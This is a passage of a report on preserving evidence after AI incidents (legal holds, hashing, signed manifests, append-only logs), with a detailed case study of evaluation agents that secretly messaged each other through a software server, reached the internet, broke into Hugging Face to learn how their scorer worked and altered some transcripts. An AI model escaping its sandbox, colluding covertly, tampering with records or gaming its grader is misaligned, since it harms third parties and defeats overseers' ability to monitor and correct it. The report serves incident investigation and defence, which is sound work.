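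A provider or deployer can instead choose which records to keep based on what the system was able to do. The firm might keep every conversation in which the adviser called the transaction tool, whether or not anything looked wrong. That would preserve the unauthorised transaction and thousands of normal ones for comparison, but it would miss conversations with clients who took the bad advice and bought the product elsewhere.

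A firm that holds its own logs can keep complete records without giving up control of its secrets. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began rolling out in phases in autumn 2026, lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement called Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI learns only the type and severity of any problem the software finds. At the AWS prices used earlier, storing the text of a million of the adviser's answers would cost the firm less than a dollar a month.

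However, the firm may be at fault, and an investigator would depend on it to keep the evidence and hand it over. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers store these logs under their own retention policies, so some may choose a short period. Investigators also can't search all customers' logs together. If poisoned fine-tuning data caused the steering, other firms' assistants may have recommended the same product, but investigators would have to ask each firm separately.

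Encryption with controlled release lets the provider keep the text without being free to read it. OpenAI already has a version of this called Private Retention, which holds encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review. A stricter version would split the key among several holders, as with archived weights. If the provider also encrypted each conversation under a separate key, it could release the client's conversation without opening anyone else's. It could also delete a conversation by destroying its key, even if encrypted copies remained in backups.

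This compromise does little more than delay an investigator who knows which conversation to ask for. It is much worse for finding incidents that nobody has reported, because a search like Anthropic's has to examine everything. Software could run that search inside a sealed system and report only the matches, but the key holders would have to agree to that in advance. Encryption also doesn't fully resolve the privacy objection, since a court could still order the holders to open the archive.

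De-identification removes names, account numbers and similar details. The remaining text is enough to measure how often the adviser recommended the product, and often enough to see how it argued. But removing these details makes victims harder to identify and one person's conversations harder to connect over several weeks. Replacing each name with a consistent code would keep the connections but also make the person easier to identify. De-identified text also differs from what the model received, so a replay can only be approximate. In the unauthorised transaction, the account number may be the most important part of the tool call. Even without names, a client who describes a rare illness and a small town may be easy to recognise.

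The provider or firm could also delete the text and keep only a hash of each message, about 32 MB for a million messages. If the client supplied her own copy, the hash would show whether she had changed it. Copying text out of a chat window can change spaces or punctuation, and therefore the hash, so the client should be able to export her messages as a file. The hashes would need a salt, which the system could give only to the client. But if she lost her copy, or withheld it to hide something, the investigator would have no text to read.

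The client sees only part of the context window, but the firm may be able to reconstruct much of the rest. Its system prompt, tool definitions and product documents are the same for many clients and contain little personal information, so it can keep them for years. Combining these with the client's messages and the adviser's answers might reproduce the original context window, and a saved hash of the whole window would confirm an exact match. Tool results and the adviser's memory of the client would be harder to recover, because they are personal and the client may never have seen them.

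For the adviser, the most practical arrangement is probably for the firm to keep full records of conversations that involve transactions and for the provider to keep only hashes of them. The provider would then hold no readable text. If the client complained, the firm could still delete the records, but it couldn't edit them without detection.

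## Freezing evidence and proving it has not changed

Much of what investigators can establish months later depends on what the firm does on the day the client complains. Even if the firm means to keep the adviser's conversations, a scheduled job could delete one that night, or an engineer could fix the adviser before anyone has copied it.

### The first day

Lawyers usually declare a legal hold, which suspends normal deletion of records that may be evidence. Some agent software deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, so the evidence may be gone before a lawyer acts. It would be safer to let any engineer or complaints handler start a temporary hold of perhaps 72 hours, which only a lawyer outside the operating team could extend, narrow or lift. A false alarm would then mean storing the records for three extra days. The person who wrote the adviser's system prompt should be able to start a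 hold but not end one.

The hold should cover the affected client's conversations and a sample of other conversations from the same weeks for comparison. The firm can then work through these steps:

1. Suspend deletion. Stop every job that deletes or overwrites logs, sessions, backups or old versions. Send the provider the relevant request numbers and ask it to do the same. If the client complained 20 days after the conversation, a provider with a 30-day limit will delete its copy in 10 days.
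2. Capture short-lived state. Take a snapshot of the adviser's virtual machine, including its memory, which may hold unfinished tasks and context windows that the software has not yet logged. Writing 64 GB of memory to disk at 1 GB per second takes about a minute.
3. Copy the configuration and the retrieval store. This includes the system prompt, filters, tool permissions, customer memory, documents and search index. Use a database snapshot, because copying file by file while people are editing can combine the old version of one document with the new version of another.
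4. Pin the weights. The provider marks the checkpoint and its serving software as undeletable and exempts them from scheduled retirement. The firm's investigators request the dated snapshot, even if clients move to another version.
5. Hash every file, and list the names, sizes and hashes in a manifest.
6. Sign the manifest and get a trusted timestamp for it.
7. Copy everything to storage that the operating team can't change, and check the hashes again on arrival.
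8. Log every later access, including who opened which file, when and why.

Capturing the provider's GPU memory is rarely worth the effort if the tokens and weights are preserved. It would also collect other customers' data.

For the outside copy, cloud companies sell write-once storage where even an administrator can't delete a file before a set date. The operating team shouldn't own the account, because closing it may delete everything in it.

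In the case that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, the firm freezes its retrieval store and exports its traces with hashes and timestamps. This preserves the deployment only as it stood when the firm made the copy. If somebody removed the fraudulent passage a week earlier, the frozen store won't contain it, and the firm will need an older dated copy.

### Signatures, timestamps and append-only logs

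A hash stored next to a file offers little protection, because anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the hash as well. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The signer turns a hash h into a signature s:

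s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can then check that

sᵉ mod n = h

With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the signature for a hash of 2 is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 33, which is 29. To check the signature, a verifier divides 29³ = 24,389 by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, the original hash. Forging a signature is easy here because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d. In real systems, n typically has more than 600 digits, no publicly known method can factor it in a practical amount of time, and the software pads the hash before signing it.

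The signer could still backdate the signature by setting its own clock back. To prevent this, the firm sends the manifest's hash, but not the files, to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the hash and time together.

Logs need a different method because they keep growing. Singh, in *Inference-layer decision trace logging and coordinated multi-component rollback for AI Incident Response*, describes a log that gains a record each time the model runs, with a hash linking each record to the one before it:

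Lᵢ = SHA-256(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Editing record 500 changes L₅₀₀ and every later value, but an operator who controls the whole log can recompute them. A million of the adviser's request records take up less than a gigabyte, so rebuilding the chain would take seconds. The chain therefore protects the log only if an outsider holds a recent value. The firm could send the latest 32-byte value to the timestamping authority every hour, about 280 KB a year. Anyone altering a record would then have to do it before the next hourly submission to avoid detection.

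| Method | What it proves | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is unchanged since somebody hashed it | The adviser was running on a different file |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this hash | The provider signed a false record, or someone stole the key |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by that time | The firm edited it the day before |
| Append-only log, with outside copies of its latest hash | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries covered by those copies | The software never wrote an entry for the transaction |
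| Access log | Which accounts opened the evidence through the storage system | Somebody altered a working copy and reported results from it |

### Hashing a 1 TB set of weights

Suppose the adviser's weights take up 1 TB, in 200 files of 5 GB each. SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so extra processor cores can't speed up the hashing of a single file, but they can hash different files at the same time. The table uses assumed speeds of 2 GB per second for a core with built-in SHA-256 instructions and 0.5 GB per second for an older core.

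| Set-up | Bottleneck | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One older core | Hashing, 0.5 GB per second | 33 minutes |
| One newer core | Hashing, 2 GB per second | 8 minutes |
| 16 newer cores, fast solid-state disks | Reading, 5 GB per second | 3 minutes |
| 16 newer cores, one hard disk | Reading, 0.25 GB per second | 67 minutes |

Copying the files over a 10-gigabit network connection takes at least another 13 minutes, and the receiving machine then hashes them again. Signing takes a fraction of a second because the signature covers only the manifest. On reasonably fast disks the provider could finish within an hour, so the size of the weights is not a good reason to skip hashing them.

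Hashing each file separately also shows which file has changed. If a regulator checks the archive six months later and one of the 200 hashes doesn't match, the mismatch alone can't distinguish a disk error that flipped a single bit from deliberate retraining of that part of the model. If a second copy still matches the manifest, the provider can use it to replace the file, and comparing the two versions shows how much of the file changed.

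All this shows that the archived weights haven't changed since the provider hashed them. To show that they produced the recommendation on March 11, the investigator has to compare their hash with the one in that day's request record. A match is strong evidence if the serving software computed the recorded hash as it loaded the weights. The record and the archive must use the same hashing method, because hashing a manifest gives a different value from hashing all the files as one stream. Some servers quantize the weights after loading them, so the investigator also has to check the recorded number format.

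If nobody recorded a hash in March, the investigator can use forced replay instead, but it is weaker evidence that the archived model gave the advice.

Model weights can be dangerous to open. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies warned of malware embedded in model weights in a guidance paper. Some file formats allow code in the file to run when a program loads it. Hashing only reads the bytes, so investigators should hash the files before loading a copy on an isolated machine.

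### Evidence that keeps changing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model signing specification that standardises the manifest. The manifest lists a hash for each file, and the signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not change the weights. Developers can sign with their own key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email address and records the signature in a public append-only log. They can sign datasets the same way.

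The specification works best for a finished release, which a developer signs once and thousands of people download. The signature doesn't show which server loaded the model. It also covers a fixed set of files, so a firm that edits its retrieval store 40 times a day needs 40 new signatures each day.

Under ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on handling digital evidence, handlers should document and justify what they do, and use methods that someone else could repeat with the same result. This is simple for a seized disk, because two careful copies have the same hash. It is harder for a live retrieval store, where two copies made an hour apart may have different hashes even though nobody did anything wrong. The standard allows for live systems, provided the handler records any unavoidable change, who made it and why.

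Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider such standards a useful foundation but note that the standards don't describe weights, prompts, retrieved passages or tool records in detail. They also list chain of custody for changing data as an unsolved problem, particularly when evidence passes between organisations.

Snapshots and a log of edits would solve much of the problem for the retrieval store. Suppose the firm signs a snapshot at midnight and another when the hold begins at 3 pm, and logs 37 edits in between. Applying those edits to the midnight copy should reproduce the afternoon copy exactly. If the two match, the investigator can apply only the first 21 edits to the midnight copy and see the documents as they were when the adviser recommended the product. If they don't, somebody probably changed the store without logging it. The comparison should cover the documents but not the search index,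 because rebuilding an index can give a slightly different result each time.

Investigators also create new records, for instance by having a model summarise thousands of transcripts. Logging guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats such outputs as derived data, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The guidance advises federal agencies to keep each output linked to the original record, with enough detail for someone to reproduce or challenge it. In the adviser case, that would mean saving the summarising model's version, its prompt and every transcript it read.

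### Fixes that destroy evidence

The adviser may still be talking to clients while the firm makes its copies. If the adviser talks to 50 clients an hour, two hours of copying exposes 100 more people to the fraud.

Ordinary security teams sometimes delay a fix on purpose. A joint advisory summarised by Security Magazine lists two common mistakes: fixing affected systems too early, because the attacker may notice and change tactics, and failing to preserve logs, which it says organisations should keep for at least a year. The advice to keep logs also applies to AI incidents, but the advice to wait mostly doesn't, since letting the adviser carry on for a week to see what it does would cost clients money.

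The firm can often stop the harm without erasing anything. In a talk for a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that containing an agent requires restricting what it is authorised to do, whereas ordinary containment isolates segments of a network. The firm should first save the old permission settings. It could then revoke the adviser's access to the transaction tool, send clients to a human and suspend the software without closing it. This takes seconds and leaves the disk and memory almost unchanged.

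Many other obvious fixes overwrite something.

| Fix | What it can destroy | What to do first or at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the model or agent | The combination of versions that failed | Save the full configuration; send clients to the old version and keep the new one for testing |
| Clear the cache | Stored keys and values, and any sign that the cache was faulty | Direct new requests to an empty cache and leave the old one in place until someone copies it |
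| Restart the container | Memory, temporary files and logs stored inside it | Take a snapshot, then start a replacement alongside the suspended original |
| Edit the system prompt | The exact wording in force | Save the edit as a new version with its own hash |
| Clean the retrieval store or agent memory | The bad passage, and when and how it arrived | Hide the entry from searches without deleting it |
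| Retrain the model | The old weights, if the new ones overwrite them | Archive the checkpoint and the fine-tuning data |

Several of these fixes appear in the *AI Incident Response Framework* of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, summarises its recovery advice, which is to roll back fine-tuned models or agent states, redact unsafe memory or embeddings (the numerical form a retrieval store uses to index its documents), update retrieval sources, and retrain if the incident involved training data. These steps are reasonable once the evidence has been copied. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, separately urges organisations to plan how they would capture prompts, session context, agent memory and tool calls before they disappear.

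The framework also advises organisations to prepare by switching on prompt logs and defining suppliers' responsibilities in contracts. For the adviser's firm, the contract is probably more valuable than the logs, because the provider has no other obvious reason to answer an urgent request from one customer.

A well-designed rollback can itself preserve some information. Singh proposes treating the weights, settings, connected services, safety policy and a reference to the training data as one unit with a single identifier. The software checks that all five are compatible and restores them together. This prevents an engineer from restoring the old weights under the new prompt and losing track of which combination was running. The identifier helps only if somebody has kept the five components, and it doesn't cover the adviser's memory or unfinished tasks.

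Sometimes there is no time to capture anything. If the adviser keeps moving money after the firm has revoked its permissions, someone should shut the machine down at once, accept the loss of whatever was in memory, and write down the time and the reason. In the European Union, providers of high-risk systems must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later finding about the cause.

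### The US practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI.) They build on the general guidance in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though NSA (2026) encouraged every organisation that uses the technology to adopt them.

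In the response stage, practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Although evidence is listed first, a developer doesn't necessarily have to finish copying it before stopping an agent, because practice 1 calls for ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly.

Practice 1 also calls for automated enforcement of a policy for defined scenarios, which makes it easier to stop an agent and preserve evidence at the same time. When a monitor detects a breach, the software could suspend the agent, revoke its permissions and start a snapshot within the same second. It could then terminate the agent when the snapshot is complete, after a limit of perhaps five minutes, or immediately if the agent is still acting. An automatic stop that only terminated the agent would destroy its working state.

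In practice 1, the agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that agents can't use leftover files to coordinate with each other. But erasing a machine after each run also erases the evidence on it, which is a serious concern after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where some evidence was lost. Developers should send logs to outside storage throughout the run. The agent must not be able to write to that storage, since the agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

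Developers should also copy anything they find when they search for channels that let agents persist or communicate. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, explains that agents could use such channels to leave notes and work together in secret. Those notes might be the best record of what the agents were trying to do, and a routine clean-up would delete them.

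The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, such as unauthorised financial transactions. But they count actions caused by a malicious prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. The adviser's transaction might be a control incident if the model went wrong by itself, but an ordinary security incident if an attacker poisoned it. Nobody can know which until investigators have examined the evidence, so the adviser's firm should start the hold before it classifies the incident. It should do the same for what the agencies call near-misses, where a control incident was likely but didn't happen.

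Johnson reports that the agencies want each developer to have a shut-down policy and want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The executive who approves a restart should first get written confirmation that the copies are complete and that their hashes match. Practice 7 already includes verifying containment before agents resume, so this would add one item to an existing check.

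### Rehearsing with one old output

Most of this procedure depends on records that existed before the incident. Lambros warned that forensics "collapse" without a "reproducibility envelope" captured in advance, which means everything needed to reproduce the system's behaviour. Practice 2 includes drills for detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill would reveal little about the records if the team reconstructed an incident it had prepared for and its own engineers filled the gaps from memory.

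A better test is for somebody outside the team, such as an internal auditor, to choose one real output from two or three months ago without warning. The output should predate the last model update and involve a tool call. The auditor gets only the client's name, the date and the adviser's answer, and has two days to reconstruct the rest from the archive and written instructions. That means finding the request record, fetching each component by its hash, checking the signatures and timestamps, and having the provider run a forced replay on the archived weights, with simulated tools as in any replay.

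The auditor should also reconstruct the human decisions. On December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of both what its AI did and what instructions, decisions and warnings people gave, according to Robinson (2026), *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. In the rehearsal, the auditor would need to find out who approved the system prompt in force that day and whether anyone had objected.

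Failures would show up in different places:

- A record contains a hash, but the archive has no file to match. A deletion job may have removed the file, or nobody saved it.
- The file exists but its hash is different. Software may have changed the spacing, or somebody may have edited the text.
- The signature is valid, but nobody can say who controlled the key at the time.
- The provider deleted its part of the record after 30 days.
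- The model runs, but gives very low probabilities to many of the words in the recorded answer. The archive is probably missing a setting, a hidden message or the right version of the weights.
- The auditor has to ask an engineer how something works, which means that the instructions are incomplete.
- The access log doesn't show the files that the auditor has just opened.

The auditor should also change one byte in a spare copy and confirm that the verification software rejects it, because software that approves every file would otherwise pass the rehearsal.

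One reconstruction can miss a fault that affects only some records. If 5% of records are incomplete, one chosen at random has a 5% chance of being incomplete. A program can check with little computation whether every hash in a record leads to a stored file, and running it on 59 random records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one incomplete record.

The firm should time a practice hold separately, starting from a simulated complaint on a Friday evening. If it takes 30 hours to suspend deletion and some logs last only 24, the oldest logs the firm needs will already be gone.

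## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and which records survived

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested many of these records in practice. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but some of them found they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, the server from which they installed software, and also used it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events on its side. OpenAI's own security alert came on July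 19, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The other account, a technical report by OpenAI, covers the security failures and the company's review of the models' training. Both accounts are unusually specific about which records the investigators could use, though neither is a study of record-keeping.

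### What the investigators received

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

| Record | What survived | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, July 7 to 13 | About 1,300, with the full written reasoning | Gaps from container restarts; some transcripts end early |
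| Messages and files on the main board | More than 70,000 | OpenAI copied them a week after agents had gained administrator rights |
| Messages from before July 6 | Possibly a copy in storage that OpenAI preserved | The live server lost them all |
| Times of individual actions | Rough start and end times for each transcript | Investigators got exact times for only 20 actions |
| The main research model | The weights, encrypted | The investigators could not run it |
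| Training records | Enough for OpenAI to review past runs | Outside the investigators' scope |

The transcripts were the best of this evidence. They contained the agents' raw reasoning, whereas the OpenClaw transcripts described earlier contained only the provider's summaries. Many were millions of tokens long. The message board was in a worse state because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each. The investigators identified 5,855 files among the 1.2 million entries and decoded 4,489 of them.

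As with Anthropic's test transcripts, a 30-day limit would have been too short. The last transcripts from the attack would have been deleted on August 12, and the investigators didn't receive the fullest set until August 15.

### Messages from before July 6

The agents had been using Artifactory for months. OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, when an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. By July 4 the traffic had grown so heavy that the server failed. OpenAI replaced it on July 6 with a newly installed one, and told Wijk and colleagues that the replacement had erased every message. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss as a side effect of the rebuild.

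According to OpenAI's technical report, responders took the old server offline on July 5 and "preserved its storage", so the messages may have survived. This is compatible with starting again on an empty server, since a company can do that and still keep a copy of the old disk. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the copy includes the messages. It can still quote the one from May 12, although the text could have come from the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

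Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6, from the agent OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator access, on June 26. They saw no messages from the ten days after June 26 and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Somebody could check that assurance if the preserved storage contains the old board.

### Gaps and doubts in the later records

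Each agent ran its commands in a container that sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. These restarts removed the most recent part of the agent's transcript and working memory, but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had written but had no record of writing. The investigators estimate that restarts erased the record of 3% to 4% of the activity of agents that had found the board. Sending each step to storage outside the container as it happened would have prevented most of this loss.

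The timing of the copy is a bigger worry, because agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on July 13 and OpenAI didn't copy the message store until July 20. In between, an agent could have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded, and they think large changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them. However, they had no transcripts from after July 13, so they couldn't check the week when tampering would have been easiest. An append-only log of writes to the server, with its latest hash stored elsewhere, could have shown whether any messages were changed or deleted.

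Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents under investigation had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Hashing the transcripts when they were collected would not have resolved this disagreement, because it is about changes made before then.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which one, or why. The logs of the software that starts and stops agents would probably show both. The cause matters because the attack lost most of its momentum at that moment, apparently by accident.

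OpenAI's clean-up on July 20 may have removed other evidence. The company reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild the whole cluster, and it does not say whether it copied the disks first. It did preserve the files in an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and only then removed them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face. The two cases were connected because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, and OpenAI's server name had appeared in its investigation.

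### Estimating how much was missing

To measure the gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93. For six more they could identify the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended too early or a restart had erased that period. They could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

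They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. With only 100 messages, sampling error alone gives 95% ranges of about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second. The sample fits the second conclusion well, but "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than 100 messages can justify. Both figures also depend on the AI agents that did the searching having matched the messages correctly.

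The method works because it checks one record against another. If the investigators had sampled from the transcripts instead, they would have found every action they looked for and learned nothing about missing ones. The adviser's firm could run a similar check by taking 100 transactions from its bank's records and looking for each in its own logs.

Because the method relies on random samples of messages from the board, it cannot detect deleted messages or agents that took part without posting. The investigators also know that some communication happened elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory, but agents also shared files through outside services. The investigators' scans suggest that this sharing was a small minority of the total.

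Tracing messages to their authors had its greatest effect before the final dataset existed. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing one because rebuilding the full record would take much longer. The investigators then tried to trace a sample of messages and could identify who wrote only three of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced six, and when it repeated the test on about 300 messages, it could trace 25%. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity and invited the investigators back to examine a much larger set.

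Because transcripts were missing, the investigators had mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage of a joint project. From the larger set, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. Anyone who receives a selection of records from the company under investigation should run a test like this before drawing conclusions.

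### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. (Many of the website replies were available only because the agents had reached the internet without permission.)

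They placed the other actions by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent saw the time t₁, then t₂, with n steps between them, the estimated time of step k is

t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 and later 14:20, with 40 steps in between. The formula puts the tenth step at 14:05. If one of the first ten steps ran a program for 15 minutes, the true time would be much later.

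The investigators tested the formula by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden ones usually had a neighbour close by.

The investigators then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, an agent had seen a clock, and the investigators' times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, and they were accurate to within a few minutes. But if one in ten of all the estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would contain none of the bad ones 35% of the time. The investigators expect errors of hours in some places, especially near the beginning and end of transcripts.

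The results also fit OpenAI's timeline, which the investigators hadn't seen, although they had used earlier timelines from both companies for some technical details. The investigators put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10 and the first commands run on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 the next day. OpenAI's times are 09:41 and 16:07. The accounts seem to differ on whether the message board began at 16:01 or around 23:00 on July 8, probably because its founder spent about seven hours testing what it could write there before leaving a message for anyone else.

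These times are precise enough to outline a four-day attack, but not to determine which of two agents made a discovery first if they made it a minute apart. OpenAI could look up 20 exact times, so at least some of this information had survived in a form that was slow to retrieve. Storing an eight-byte timestamp with each action would have taken only about 1 GB, even if each of the 1,300 transcripts contained 100,000 actions.

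### The investigators' own records

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule it out. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. It also made ordinary errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early graph.

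This analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check it against the transcripts only while they were at OpenAI. In some footnotes, they admit that they added an anecdote after leaving and couldn't confirm a detail. In one case, they had lost track of which agent wrote a passage of reasoning. A file recording the transcript and position of every quotation would have let them, or a later investigator, find the source.

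### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues could use GPT-5.6 Sol freely but had no access to the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. In an update dated July 28, the day before the first visit, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, and removed the copies from their original locations.

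The weights have survived, so later investigations are still possible. Restricting access to them was reasonable, since the model had just helped break into another company. But the investigators needed a way to run the model on an isolated machine with simulated tools, and they didn't get one.

Without the research model, the investigators had to rely on what the agents wrote. For instance, when the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour was classified by motive, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This evidence is useful, but a transcript can make a model look safer than it is, as Anthropic found when it replayed its own incidents. With the research model, an investigator could have removed the other agents' messages from a saved context window and measured how often the agent still joined the attack.

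A narrower open question is why the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. The investigators suggest that the agents may have learned this in training or inferred it from the published paper on ExploitGym. Running the model again without the paper in its context window would help to separate these explanations.

Wijk and colleagues report no work on activations, and without the model they could not have recomputed any. OpenAI says it reviewed its models' reasoning, actions and outputs, but doesn't mention activations. Saved activations would probably have taken up petabytes, but OpenAI could still recompute them from the encrypted weights, except where a restart had erased part of the input. The recomputed activations might show whether the agents recognised that the attack was forbidden in cases where they never wrote that it was.

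The investigators did not examine the training data. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about the model's training. OpenAI reviewed saved records of training runs itself. In one run that contributed to the research model, it found that the agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. It also found attempts in which the model cheated and was rewarded.

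OpenAI believes the habit of leaving messages came from training in which it rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. This is plausible, and one of the researchers METR interviewed suggested something similar. To test it, OpenAI would have to repeat part of the training without that tool. No outsider has been able to check the records behind the explanation.

OpenAI also used the saved transcripts to test its safeguards. It reports that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI says it used hindsight from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use transcripts from an incident that wasn't used to improve the monitor.

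### The argument over scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the dates were restricted, that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and that OpenAI's report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' instructions only in general terms, so outside researchers can't repeat the test exactly.

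The agreement's dates excluded the first messages in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The agreement also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, and three subjects from METR's general proposal for such investigations, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. For preservation, the end date was the most damaging restriction, because it kept the investigators from examining the week when agents had the best chance to change the message store.

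OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators openly defend the arrangement. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh experience could discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. The investigators acknowledge that these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions and supplying more data on request.

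Their defence is persuasive but incomplete. OpenAI had no evident obligation to admit them, and the increase from about 80 transcripts to 1,300 is good evidence that it responded to criticism. But an investigator who has to worry about being invited back is in a weak position to demand a record the company would prefer not to share.

### The attorneys general and California

State governments can demand records without an invitation. On August 4, between METR's first and second visits, 15 state attorneys general gave OpenAI formal notice to preserve every record of the incident. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the demand covers any notes the agent left for "future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls.

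The notice came two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role and about a month after the live server lost its earlier messages. It couldn't recover those messages or anything OpenAI erased when it reinstalled machines on July 20. It could still protect the storage from July 5, the encrypted weights, the training records and the exact times that OpenAI found slow to retrieve. A demand to preserve records doesn't give the states the right to see them, but it makes any later deletion much harder to excuse.

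California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. If the case depends on what the company should have noticed, the most important records will be from before July 7, a period METR barely saw. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. The alert, that advice and whatever remains of the old message board would help a court judge how much warning OpenAI had.

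## What laws require developers to keep, and what has been proposed

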